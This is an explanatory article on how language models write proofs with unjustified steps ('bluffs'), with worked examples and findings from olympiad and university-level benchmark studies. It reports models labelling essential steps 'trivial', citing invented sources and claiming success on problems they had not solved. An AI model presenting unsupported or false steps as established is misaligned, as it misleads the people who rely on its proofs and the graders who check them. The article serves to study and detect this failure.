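# Unjustified steps and bluffing in mathematical proofs written by language models

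## What is a proof, and when is a step in it unjustified?

A mathematical proof is an argument in which every step follows from the assumptions, from earlier steps or from results that mathematicians have already established. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that may read well whether or not the argument holds. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, lists among the threats to the discipline that automated tools produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. According to the declaration, mathematicians value a proof because it gives its conclusion the highest degree of certainty and because it shows why the conclusion is true. If even one step only looks justified,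 the argument no longer provides that certainty.

### Proofs, lemmas and the steps that authors leave out

In the textbook picture, each line of a proof is a simple consequence of earlier lines or of theorems already proved. *Accepted proofs* (2023) presents this as the naive belief of working mathematicians. Short proofs do look like this, such as the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

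Longer proofs are often divided using lemmas, which are auxiliary statements that the author proves on the way to the main result and then uses like any other established fact. Mathematicians differ on how many lemmas a paper should have. Doob, Carlitz and colleagues (1962), in *Manual for Authors of Mathematical Papers*, advised authors to isolate part of an argument as a lemma if they use it at least twice later. Poonen (2026), in *Practical Suggestions for Mathematical Writing*, recommends lemmas even for single use, since they reduce how much a reader must keep in mind at once. An author may also cite a lemma from someone else's paper instead of proving it, and Poonen wants the citation to include a theorem or page number.

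Even the most painstaking published proofs omit steps. *Rigour and Proof* (Tatton-Brown, 2020) discusses a beginners' textbook proof that the square of a nonzero real number a is positive. The proof starts from axioms about positive numbers and considers two cases. If a is positive, then so is a · a. If −a is positive, then so is (−a)(−a), which equals a². The proof spells out almost all of its logical structure, but it gives no argument for the equality a² = (−a)(−a), which rests on two facts that the textbook leaves to the reader as exercises.

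Research papers omit far more steps. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, a study based on 95 interviews with journal editors and publishers' staff, Greiffenhagen (2024) points out that a proof with every detail would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. Leaving steps out is an accepted part of communicating the idea.

Doob and colleagues told authors to write for experts and near-experts and to omit routine computations, meaning those that don't depend on "unexpected tricks". Goss (2018), passing on advice from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre in *Some Hints on Mathematical Style*, asks that a proof leave readers with both the confidence and the ability to fill in details if they need to. Together, these give a working rule that a proof may omit a step if the intended reader could fill it in quickly and without a new idea. But Goss wants computations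 on which the main results depend to appear in full, so that readers can choose whether to check them.

Tatton-Brown takes up a standard from the philosopher John Burgess, on which a rigorous author presents enough steps to convince readers that a full breakdown into obvious steps is possible in principle. Tatton-Brown thinks this is basically right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain where the conviction comes from or what makes it reliable. This omission is serious for fluent text, since good prose can convince readers even when no breakdown exists. Readers can, however, test their ability to fill in a step by trying to write the missing lines.

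Feeling that a claim is obvious is a poor substitute for that test. The Jordan curve theorem states that a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into two regions, an inside and an outside. Most people would find this obvious. The mathematician Bernard Bolzano noticed that it needed a proof, but Camille Jordan didn't publish one until 1887, more than thirty years after Bolzano's death.

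Under this rule, whether a step is legitimate also depends on the audience. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a test of university-level proofs, has two marking standards for each problem. The course standard requires textbook definitions and explicit derivations, while the expert standard allows a solver to skip whatever is trivial to a specialist. One problem concerns a graph, a network of n points called vertices, in which any n/2 vertices together have at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some fixed α > 0. Since no set can have more than n neighbours, α cannot exceed one half. The course standard lists it as a fault to use a bound of this sort without deriving it, but the corresponding entry in the expert standard does not. Under both standards, a solver loses marks for applying the assumption to a set of more than n/2 vertices without first picking out n/2 of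 them, even though one sentence would repair the argument.

Even for a fixed audience, the boundary between justified and unjustified steps is unclear. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research-active mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. Some verdicts of "unjustified" will therefore remain matters of judgement, and any such verdict is easier to defend if the author knew in advance what the reader would demand.

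### Gaps, unjustified steps and bluffs

The sentence "the sum of two odd numbers is clearly even" harmlessly omits a proof, since anyone who knows school algebra can supply the line of calculation. The sentence "n² + n + 41 is clearly always prime", where n is a whole number starting from 0, has the same form but is false. The expression is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 40 · 41 + 41 = 41². Testing a dozen small values would reassure a reader about the second sentence, so the difference between the two emerges only when someone tries to write down the argument.

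The claim about primes is a false step, so no argument can justify it. Other claims about the same formula have milder faults or none. Stating that "n² + n + 41 is always odd" without proof omits only a routine step. n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is even, so their product is even and adding 41 makes it odd.

"Clearly, no prime below 41 ever divides n² + n + 41" is true but harder to verify, because the proof needs an idea that the reader has to supply. If a prime p divides the value at n, it also divides the value at r, the remainder when n is divided by p. For p below 41, that remainder is at most 36, so the value at r is one of the primes at the start of the list. That prime is at least 41, so p cannot divide it. An author who writes only "clearly" has asserted a true step without justifying it. An author who writes "the values are prime for n from 0 to 39,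 and I have no argument for larger n" has also left a gap, but admits it and so does not mislead the reader.

A gap is a missing piece of argument that may or may not be possible to supply. An unjustified step is a claim, true or false, that is made in the proof but not established there. The remark about odd values is not an unjustified step, because its intended reader can establish it immediately.

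Even an eminent mathematician can reach a true conclusion by an unjustified step. Tatton-Brown recounts how Jacob Bernoulli found the sum 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … by subtracting one infinite series from another, although he knew that the first series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, had an infinite total. His answer, 1, is correct, but the subtraction is unjustified because the difference of two infinite totals has no definite value. A sound proof shows that the first n terms add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows.

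For someone checking a proof, a missing argument and a concealed error can look the same. Greiffenhagen found that referees rarely discover an outright mistake. More often they reach a step they cannot follow, where, as one interviewee put it, the text gets from line three to line four by a miracle. In some of the reports he collected, referees admit that they cannot tell how serious the gap is. While Nick Katz was refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, he emailed Wiles a stream of questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one led to a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles later proved the theorem.

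A bluff is an unjustified step presented as if it were established. The word is used in this field because of *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tested early-2025 models on competition problems. The study reported that OpenAI's o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps by labelling them "trivial", even though the models had been told that human judges would grade their answers, that they should include all steps, and that they would lose marks for skipping important ones. A bluff can also be a flat assertion or a reference to a lemma that nobody can find.

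In everyday speech, a bluffer knows that the hand is weak. The definition used here describes only the text, because a grader can establish whether an argument is on the page but has no comparable way to establish what its author, human or machine, knew or meant. Accounts of human practice also give reason for caution about intent. None of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed suggested that authors deliberately leave gaps in the hope of getting away with them, and one remarked that mistakes must be hiding somewhere because the author cannot see them, though these are only the editors' impressions. In Poonen's experience, however, people usually write that something is "clear" because they could not work out a good explanation, and sometimes because the statement is wrong. If the definition depended on intention, graders would have to decide which of these had happened in each case. Because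 it doesn't, a careful author's honest oversight also counts as a bluff, which is a harsh label for the author even though it describes the proof accurately.

Instead of bluffing, a model can abstain by stating explicitly that it has no complete proof. Mathematicians expect this of each other. Goss, for example, tells authors to say so when their paper raises a natural question they cannot answer. Petrov and colleagues observed that human contestants usually have a clear sense of whether they have solved a problem, whereas the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions among 264 attempts were two in which OpenAI's o3 stated that it could not produce a rigorous solution to one of the problems.

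### How people mark and check proofs

Mathematical olympiads are competitions for school students. Their problems have known solutions, and graders usually mark each answer from 0 to 7 using a scheme that gives partial credit for real progress. Petrov and colleagues wrote such schemes for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two people grade each problem independently. One problem asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed a given number d. Their scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for a key rearrangement of that formula, 2 for a bound on the result and 1 for finishing the proof. A contestant who doesn't prove that nᵏ has at most k digits loses the last point. The proof of that fact takes one line, since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, and a number theorist writing for colleagues would probably leave it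 out.

Journal refereeing has no such scheme, because a new result has no model solution. An editor asks a specialist to judge whether the paper is correct and important enough to publish. This referee writes a report and may ask the authors to fill gaps. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average effort at eight to ten hours per paper, and most papers get a single referee for correctness. Referees seldom read line by line. They closely check the places where they expect the real difficulty to be, and they may take a plausible passage on trust. The author remains primarily responsible for correctness, and editors value refereeing because it adds, in one interviewee's words, "a bit of certainty".

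A final-answer benchmark tests models by checking only the number or expression at the end, not the argument. A model that answers "40" when asked for the smallest n at which n² + n + 41 is not prime gets full marks whether it reasoned, remembered or guessed. These tests are easy to run but cannot detect bluffs, so Petrov and colleagues used human graders.

A formal proof is written in a programming-like language, such as Lean, so that a computer can check every inference. The Standard View, as *Epistemic Value of Proof* calls it, is that the ordinary proofs in mathematics journals are abbreviations or sketches of formal ones.

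## What forms do unjustified steps take?

Graders keep finding the same few kinds of unjustified step in proofs by language models. Most of the olympiad examples below come from models released between late 2024 and mid-2025. Newer models solve far harder problems but still make the same kinds of unjustified step. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 94 failed university-level proofs by GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. They attributed 13 of the failures to an unsupported leap, 10 to an assumption missing from the problem and 4 to a circular argument. An automatic verifier had decided which proofs failed.

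### The crucial step called "clear"

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "vague argument" for one form, and gives the example of a text which says that a series obviously converges because its terms get smaller. The word "obviously" replaces an argument here, and no valid argument could be given, because shrinking terms don't guarantee convergence. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms also add up to more than 1/2, so do the eight after that, and so on.

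A claim of this kind may also be true under a condition that nobody has checked. Kong and colleagues describe a proof that relies on a claim it asserts without argument, that every vector in an invariant subspace W is a sum of eigenvectors that also lie in W. An eigenvector of a linear map T is a nonzero vector that T multiplies by a number, and W is invariant if T maps it into itself. The claim is true if eigenvectors span the whole space, and the proof is a short calculation. For example, suppose w = u + v lies in W, where T multiplies u by 2 and v by 3. Then Tw − 3w = −u also lies in W, and therefore so does v. The claim can fail if eigenvectors do not span the space. The map that sends (x, y) to (y, 0) has the whole plane as an invariant subspace, but its eigenvectors all lie on the horizontal axis.

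Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, had seven evaluators read solutions that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Vague claims often began with "It is easy to show that..." or "One can show that...", with no supporting argument after them. The working that DeepSeek's and Google's models displayed before their answers suggested to the evaluators that these models had trouble deciding which calculations to include.

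Graders need a rule for steps that a proof calls trivial, since some really are. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by models, mostly of competition problems. The 13 judges could accept a proof that skipped a step needing little reasoning, but they were to reject one that called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, so the judges were to assume that a model that wrote "trivial" did not know the derivation.

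Phrases such as "clearly", "well-known", "standard argument" and "fundamental result" can signal an unjustified step. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) ran a small test on eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research-level questions. A program searched the proofs for such phrases, and a second model judged whether each flagged sentence made an important claim without support. The search flagged six sentences. The second model judged that five of them did, and a manual reading confirmed all five. The program crashed on the sixth, in which "well-known" referred to an elementary fact. In one of the five, Gemini called a false claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and the rest of that proof followed correctly from the claim.

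The search missed four of the eight proofs because no telltale phrase marked their unjustified steps. In one of these, the model treated an expansion formula as ordinary algebra in a setting where the formula fails. A single reader checked the proofs, and all eight were wrong, so the test cannot show whether "clearly" is rarer in correct proofs. Most of the evidence for a link between such phrases and unjustified steps still comes from graders' notes, such as those by Mahdavi and colleagues and those by Petrov and colleagues on o3-mini's use of "trivial".

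### A symmetry that is not there

Suppose a text sets out to prove that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca².

It begins "By symmetry, assume a ≥ b ≥ c", subtracts the right side from the left and factorises the difference:

a²b + b²c + c²a − ab² − bc² − ca² = (a − b)(b − c)(a − c).

The inequality is false. For a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. The proof seems to work because the factorisation is correct and, under the assumption, none of the three factors is negative, so their product isn't negative either.

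The error is in the opening words. A statement is symmetric if swapping any two of its letters leaves it unchanged, and an author can then rename the three numbers so that a is the largest and c the smallest without losing generality. The left side here is only cyclic. It stays the same when a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a, but swapping a and b turns it into b²a + a²c + c²b, which is the right side, so the swap reverses the inequality.

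Rotating the letters lets the author assume that a is the largest, but two orders remain possible, and the text covers a ≥ b ≥ c without covering a ≥ c ≥ b. In the second order, b − c is negative or zero, so the inequality is reversed. The numbers 0, 1, 2 fall under this order, since rotating them until the largest comes first gives 2, 0, 1.

The same opening is sound in a proof of Schur's inequality, which states that for numbers a, b and c that are not negative,

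a(a − b)(a − c) + b(b − a)(b − c) + c(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

Swapping two letters here only reorders the terms, so the author may assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The last term is then at least zero. The other two add up to (a − b)[a(a − c) − b(b − c)], which is at least zero because a ≥ b and a − c ≥ b − c. A grader has to carry out the swap to tell the valid use of "by symmetry" from the invalid one, because the wording is no guide.

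Dekoninck and colleagues found an appeal to symmetry in a solution by Grok 3 Mini, a model from xAI, to a geometry problem from the 2000 IMO shortlist. The problem asks for a proof that three constructed points lie on a triangle's incircle, the circle inside it that touches all three sides. The model considered an equilateral triangle and mentioned calculations for examples such as the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 2), where it attributed small discrepancies to rounding. It then concluded from "the symmetry of the configuration" and the properties of the incircle that the points lie on the circle for every acute triangle. The construction treats the three corners alike, so a general proof for one of the points would carry over to the other two. But this symmetry relates points within a single triangle, so it does not show that a result checked for one triangle holds for triangles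 of other shapes.

### From some cases to all

Grok's solution also illustrates the broader habit of checking a few cases and stating the result for all of them. To show that 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8 for every positive whole number n, a solution might compute 8, 80 and 728 and stop. One more line would complete the proof, since 9ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 = 9(9ⁿ − 1) + 8 shows that divisibility passes from each n to the next. Without that line, the three values don't prove the result, just as the forty primes given by n² + n + 41 for n = 0 to 39 don't prove that the formula always gives a prime. At n = 40 it gives 41².

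Mahdavi and colleagues give an example from the IMO shortlist in which the missing argument is longer. A labyrinth consists of n infinite straight walls, no two parallel and no three through one point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. Wherever two walls cross, a door joins the two opposite corners at which a red side meets a blue one. Morgana then places knights, who can walk through doors but not through walls. The task is to find the largest number of knights she can always place so that no two can ever meet. The model worked out the answers 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls, then gave n + 1 as the general answer, "observing the pattern".

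The answer of n + 1 is right. The n walls cut the plane into 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, and there are n(n − 1)/2 doors, one for each pair of walls. Each door joins at most two groups of regions, so at least n + 1 groups remain and Morgana can put a knight in each. Merlin can also hold her to that number. He can turn his plan of the labyrinth until no wall is vertical and paint the upper side of every wall red. Every door then leads from left to right, and a region can have only one door on its right, at its rightmost corner. A closed loop of doors would need a region with two doors on its right, so there are no loops. Every door therefore reduces the number of groups by one, and exactly n + 1 remain. The model's solution contained neither half of this argument, but a benchmark that checks only final answers would have given it full marks.

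A model can prove a special case and then claim the general result. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) comes down to this statement: if a polynomial P has n different real roots, none of them zero, and k is less than n, then P has a divisor of degree k in which no coefficient is zero. Petrov and colleagues report that Google's Flash-Thinking chose the polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, n, noted that its divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) has no zero coefficient, and declared the statement proved for every P. This example avoids the difficulty because nothing can cancel when all the roots are positive. When the roots have different signs, terms can cancel, as in (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1, which has no x term.

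Anthropic's Claude 3.7 produced a subtler version. It fixed k − 1 of the roots, which leaves at least two choices, r and s, for the last one. Apart from signs, the coefficients of the resulting divisor are the sums σ₁, σ₂, …, where σⱼ is the sum of all products of j of its roots. If Tⱼ is the same sum for the fixed roots alone, then choosing r gives σⱼ = Tⱼ + r·Tⱼ₋₁. If r and s both make σⱼ zero for the same j, subtracting the two equations gives (r − s)Tⱼ₋₁ = 0, so Tⱼ₋₁ = 0. The proof is correct up to this point. Claude then wrote "Continuing this logic" and claimed that all the T's must be zero, which is impossible because T₀ = 1. It concluded that one of the two choices leaves every coefficient nonzero.

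Petrov and colleagues identify the fault as a leap from a single index j to all indices. The roots r and s also need not fail at the same index. For example, suppose the roots are 3, 6, −9 and −2, with k = 3, and 3 and 6 are fixed. Adding −9 gives the divisor x³ − 63x + 162, which has no x² term, and adding −2 gives x³ − 7x² + 36, which has no x term. Both choices fail, although T₁ = 9 and T₂ = 18 are nonzero. The olympiad statement still holds for this polynomial, because the roots 3, −9 and −2 give x³ + 8x² − 15x − 54, whose coefficients are all nonzero.

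A correct proof can keep Claude's subtraction but needs two further ideas, which Claude replaced with the phrase "Continuing this logic". Choosing any k + 1 of the roots and leaving out each in turn gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. The first and last coefficients are never zero, so if every divisor had a zero coefficient, it would be in one of k − 1 places, and two divisors would have a zero in the same place. The subtraction then shows that the product of their common factors has two neighbouring zero coefficients. This is impossible for a polynomial whose roots are all real and different, but proving that requires a separate argument by calculus.

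### Lemmas without a proof

Sometimes the unsupported claim is a lemma on which the whole solution depends. Another shortlist problem in Mahdavi and colleagues' collection concerns n blocks that each weigh at least 1 and together weigh 2n. For every r from 0 to 2n − 2, the solver must find a set of blocks whose total weight is between r and r + 2. A model claimed, as a key observation, that any two different totals differ by at least 1 because every block weighs at least 1. The evaluators refuted this with blocks weighing 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.5, the first two of which differ by only 0.5.

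Even a true lemma of this form would not have helped, because it would show that neighbouring totals are at least 1 apart, while the model's next line uses the claim that they are at most 1 apart. Guaranteeing a total near every r requires an upper limit on the gaps.

In other cases the lemma states that a procedure works. One problem describes a social network of 2019 users. If A is friends with B and C, who are not friends with each other, an event can make B and C friends while A loses both. The task is to show that, from a given starting network, some sequence of events leaves nobody with more than one friend. A model proposed to keep applying events and asserted that the process cannot get stuck, because anyone with more than one friend always has two friends who are not friends with each other. This general claim fails for four users in a ring, where A and D are each friends with only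 B and C. An event at A makes B and C friends and leaves A with no friends. B, C and D are then all friends with one another, so each has two friends but no further event is possible. Any proof must therefore choose the events carefully and use the particular starting network.

A proof can also omit a lemma it needs, with nothing in the wording to indicate the gap. Kong and colleagues reproduce a model's proof that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The proof uses calculus to show that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and hence be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest curve. The expert who marked it called this last step a fatal error, because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same pattern of reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. If N is the largest and N is greater than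 1, then N² is larger still, which is a contradiction, so N must be 1. The only error is the assumption that a largest whole number exists.

### An inequality that points the wrong way

A single wrong sign can do the same damage as a missing lemma. Dekoninck and colleagues note that models often reverse an inequality without justification, and they give an example by DeepSeek-R1. For positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1, the statement is that

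(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2.

The solution uses the fact that the average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean. For a, b and 1 this gives a + b + 1 ≥ 3∛(ab). The first fraction equals 1 − 1/(a + b + 1), so it is at least 1 − 1/(3∛(ab)), which equals 1 − ∛c/3 because abc = 1. Adding the corresponding bounds for the other fractions shows that the whole sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S = ∛a + ∛b + ∛c.

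The model then applied the fact about averages again and correctly found that S ≥ 3. It replaced S by 3 and wrote that the sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2. But the bound is 3 − S/3, which gets smaller as S grows, so S ≥ 3 means that the bound is at most 2. This proves only that the sum is at least 3 − S/3. For a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, the bound is about 1.83, while the sum is about 2.32.

The statement is still true, and a different estimate proves it. Let a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³, so that xyz = 1. Then x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y), since the difference between the two sides is (x + y)(x − y)². Adding 1 = xyz gives a + b + 1 ≥ xy(x + y + z), so 1/(a + b + 1) ≤ z/(x + y + z). The three such bounds add up to 1, so the original sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2. R1's text also ends at the right number, and it contains no word like "clearly" that would help a reader spot the unjustified step.

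### Circular steps

A circular step assumes what the author has to prove. Few texts do so openly, but rewording can hide it well. Consider a proof that if the square of a positive whole number n is even, then n is even:

"Since n² is even, n² = 2m for some whole number m. Dividing by n gives n = 2 · (m/n). So n is twice m/n, and is therefore even."

Both equations are true, but the last sentence needs m/n to be a whole number. Since m = n²/2, m/n equals n/2, which is whole only if n is even, so the proof assumes its conclusion. A sound proof instead supposes that n is odd. Then n = 2q + 1 for some whole number q, and n² = 2(2q² + 2q) + 1, which is odd.

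Kong and colleagues describe a similarly disguised step in a model's proof that a relation is a partial order, a way of ranking some elements above others. Part of the proof was to show that no two different elements rank above each other. The model derived this from the absence of cycles, which is an equivalent claim in that setting.

Mahdavi and colleagues found a longer case. A polynomial P(x, y, z) is unchanged when z is replaced by xy − z, and likewise for two similar substitutions in x and y. The task is to show that P is a polynomial in the single expression t = x² + y² + z² − xyz. The model checked, correctly and at length, that the three substitutions leave t unchanged. Then it wrote that P depends only on t because P is unchanged too. This is the statement to be proved, and the calculations prove only its converse, that every polynomial in t is unchanged by the substitutions. The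 model's inference is not valid in general, since replacing x by −x changes neither x² nor x⁴, but x² is not a polynomial in x⁴.

### Invented and irrelevant citations

A proof can also justify a step by citing a source that does not contain the needed result. In Problem 6 of the 2025 USAMO, cupcakes are arranged around a circle, and each of n people gives every cupcake a score. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of consecutive cupcakes so that every group is worth at least 1 by that person's scores. The solver must prove that the cupcakes can be distributed so that everyone receives at least 1 by their own scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used a "Fair Partition Lemma", which it credited to two papers. Petrov and colleagues judged the citation to be invented, and they found references they could not locate in all four of the model's attempts at the problem.

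The lemma restates the problem in other notation but leaves out the word "consecutive", so the invented citation also hides a circular step. This one is worse than usual because the omission makes the lemma false. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang showed in 2014 that when people may group the items in any way they like, a division of this kind can fail to exist for three or more people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also cited a real but irrelevant source. Dekoninck and colleagues found that it referred to problem G8 of the 2004 IMO shortlist, a geometry problem, in more than 15 solutions, often to problems outside geometry. It consistently did so where it seemed to be stuck, and no other model in the study did this. One problem involved contestants in a queue who pay a euro each time they move forward. The model combined two of its equations, got an identity that holds whatever happens in the queue, and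 wrote that this did not help. It then said it would use "the argument from the ISL 2004 G8 solution notes", and stated that the contestants' positions always add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is true of any queue of n people and needs no citation.

The judges in that study had to reject any proof that relied on a source or theorem they could not readily find online. This rule suits olympiads, where solutions should need only well-known results. But research-level proofs must cite specialised papers, and *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports frequent faulty citations in such proofs, even from strong 2026 models.

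### The four error classes of *Proof or Bluff?*

For each failed solution, Petrov and colleagues' graders noted the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained and assigned it to one of four classes. The classes describe what went wrong in the mathematics, so they do not exactly match the definition of a bluff.

| Class | What it covers | Example from the 2025 USAMO | Is it a bluff? |
|---|---|---|---|
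| Logic | Fallacies and unjustified leaps | Claude 3.7 passes from one index to all (Problem 2) | Yes |
| Assumption | Unproven or false assumptions that undermine later steps | o3-mini takes a point to lie outside a circle (Problem 4) | Yes |
| Creativity | A fundamentally wrong strategy | o3-mini argues that the wrong player wins a game (Problem 3) | Not in itself |
| Algebra or arithmetic | Critical miscalculations | DeepSeek-R1 gets a sum wrong (Problem 5) | Yes, if the text states the result as fact |

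In Problem 4, a circle cuts a line at X and Y, and the task is to show that the point C is the midpoint of XY. o3-mini's solution assumed that C lies outside the circle. This contradicts the statement it was supposed to prove, because the midpoint of a chord always lies inside the circle. The assumption is a bluff even though o3-mini never wrote it down, because the later steps rely on it as settled.

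A creativity error, the choice of a wrong strategy, is not in itself a bluff, because a proof attempt can use the strategy and state that it failed without including an unjustified step. Most of the models tried to show that Bob wins the game in Problem 3, although Alice has a winning strategy. Any text that claims to complete that proof must contain an unjustified step, because its conclusion is false.

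Miscalculations are the least obvious form of unjustified step, but they fit the definition because they present a false equality as established. In Problem 5, DeepSeek-R1 calculated the sum of the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 as 1,894,391. The model ruled out a case that actually works because this number is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, or 8 · 424,377. Such a bluff is much easier to expose than a false "clearly", because anyone with a calculator can repeat the sum.

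Kong and colleagues (2026) classified errors more finely, and their counts suggest that the mix of errors changes as models improve. Unsupported leaps made up 41 of 177 failures for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a small open model, but only 13 of 94 for GPT-5.5. In GPT-5.5's most common type of failure, with 27 cases, it set out to prove the wrong conclusion, for instance by trying to refute a true statement.

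## How often do experts find such steps in olympiad solutions?

In spring 2025, expert graders rejected most of the olympiad proofs they saw from language models. By July 2026, the best systems were earning full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Graders now find serious faults mainly in proofs by weaker models and in attempts at the hardest problems.

### Eleven models at the 2025 USA olympiad

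In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues had eleven models attempt each of the six 2025 USAMO problems four times. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. Each of the four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. The graders practised on three problems from 2024, then each marked three of the six 2025 problems.

The graders did not see the models' names or preliminary working. However, five models joined the study after the first round of grading, and their solutions were not fully anonymous. The four best-scoring models were among these five, so the graders' expectations could have influenced those marks.

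The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average total, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0. The leading models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. On each of the other four problems, no model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models earned full marks, an attempt by Grok 3 at Problem 1.

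Logic was the most common of the four classes of first fault. It included unjustified leaps, wrong reasons for a step, and misreadings of what the solution had already shown. Many solutions also failed because they lacked a workable strategy, and a model often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

The models were relatively good at calculation, except for the original DeepSeek-R1. The May version made no critical miscalculations, but its solutions still lacked necessary arguments, and it scored zero in every attempt at Problems 2, 3 and 5. The graders classified only the first fault in each solution, so the distribution does not show how many unjustified steps a solution contained. For example, a solution that starts with a hopeless strategy and then calls three false claims "clear" is counted once, under creativity.

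Mahdavi and colleagues found much the same with slightly older models on IMO shortlist problems, where no model got more than 5% of its solutions right.

### The Open Proof Corpus

Six problems are too few to show how results vary with difficulty or subject. In June 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues released the Open Proof Corpus, which contains 5,062 proofs written by six models for 1,010 problems. About 84% of the problems came from competitions for school students and the rest from undergraduate competitions. The judges, who all had olympiad backgrounds, marked the proofs over four weeks. They labelled each proof correct or incorrect rather than giving points, and judged 43% to be correct.

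That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. The organisers wanted the models to succeed about half the time, and they added harder international problems when early results on national ones reached about 65%. The best model on each competition solved 92% of the problems from the Irish olympiad, 35% of those from the USAMO and 18% of those from the IMO shortlist.

The corpus also allows a comparison that depends less on this mixture. It includes 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that normally check only final answers. For these, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, asking a model again if necessary, and the judges then examined the arguments. This let the researchers estimate how far each model's score would fall if right answers also needed valid proofs.

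Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 gave the right answer about equally often. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only about 8% but o3's by almost 30%, and just 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have missed this difference. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

A solver can reach the right answer without a valid argument. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are nonnegative and add up to 3. A solver might try a = b = c = 1, get 3 and declare this the maximum. The answer is right, because (a + b + c)² − 3(ab + bc + ca) equals half the sum of (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² and so is never negative, but the solver has not proved it. The same guess also gives 3 for a²b + b²c + c²a, but 3 is not the maximum there, since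 a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0 give 4. A benchmark that checks only final answers would accept the guess for the first expression and reject it for the second.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng and colleagues (2025) checked solutions to inequality problems for logical gaps and for this kind of fault, which they call a toy case. They mainly used model graders to avoid the cost of human ones, so their results are weaker evidence of what experts would find.

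The judges of the Open Proof Corpus noted a different weakness in geometry. Models often used coordinates on easier problems, but on harder ones they tended to turn to classical theorems and lose track of the angles. In one solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a triangle PBD has PB = PD and an angle of 2γ at B, so the angle at D is also 2γ. The model instead took the angles at P and D to be equal and got 90° − γ for each, which is right only if γ = 30° and the triangle is equilateral.

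### From gold medals to full marks

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 of 42 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold medals that year. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Google DeepMind (2025) had its proofs officially graded, whereas OpenAI had former IMO medallists grade its own, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

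The proofs of the five solved problems lost no points. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said graders found Google's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", quoted in Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of the MathArena testing project, reports how AI models did on the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The organisers agreed to mark AI solutions with the same graders and marking schemes as human ones. The graders knew that the solutions came from AI but not from which model. A DeepSeek model, run inside a search program that generates, checks and revises proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

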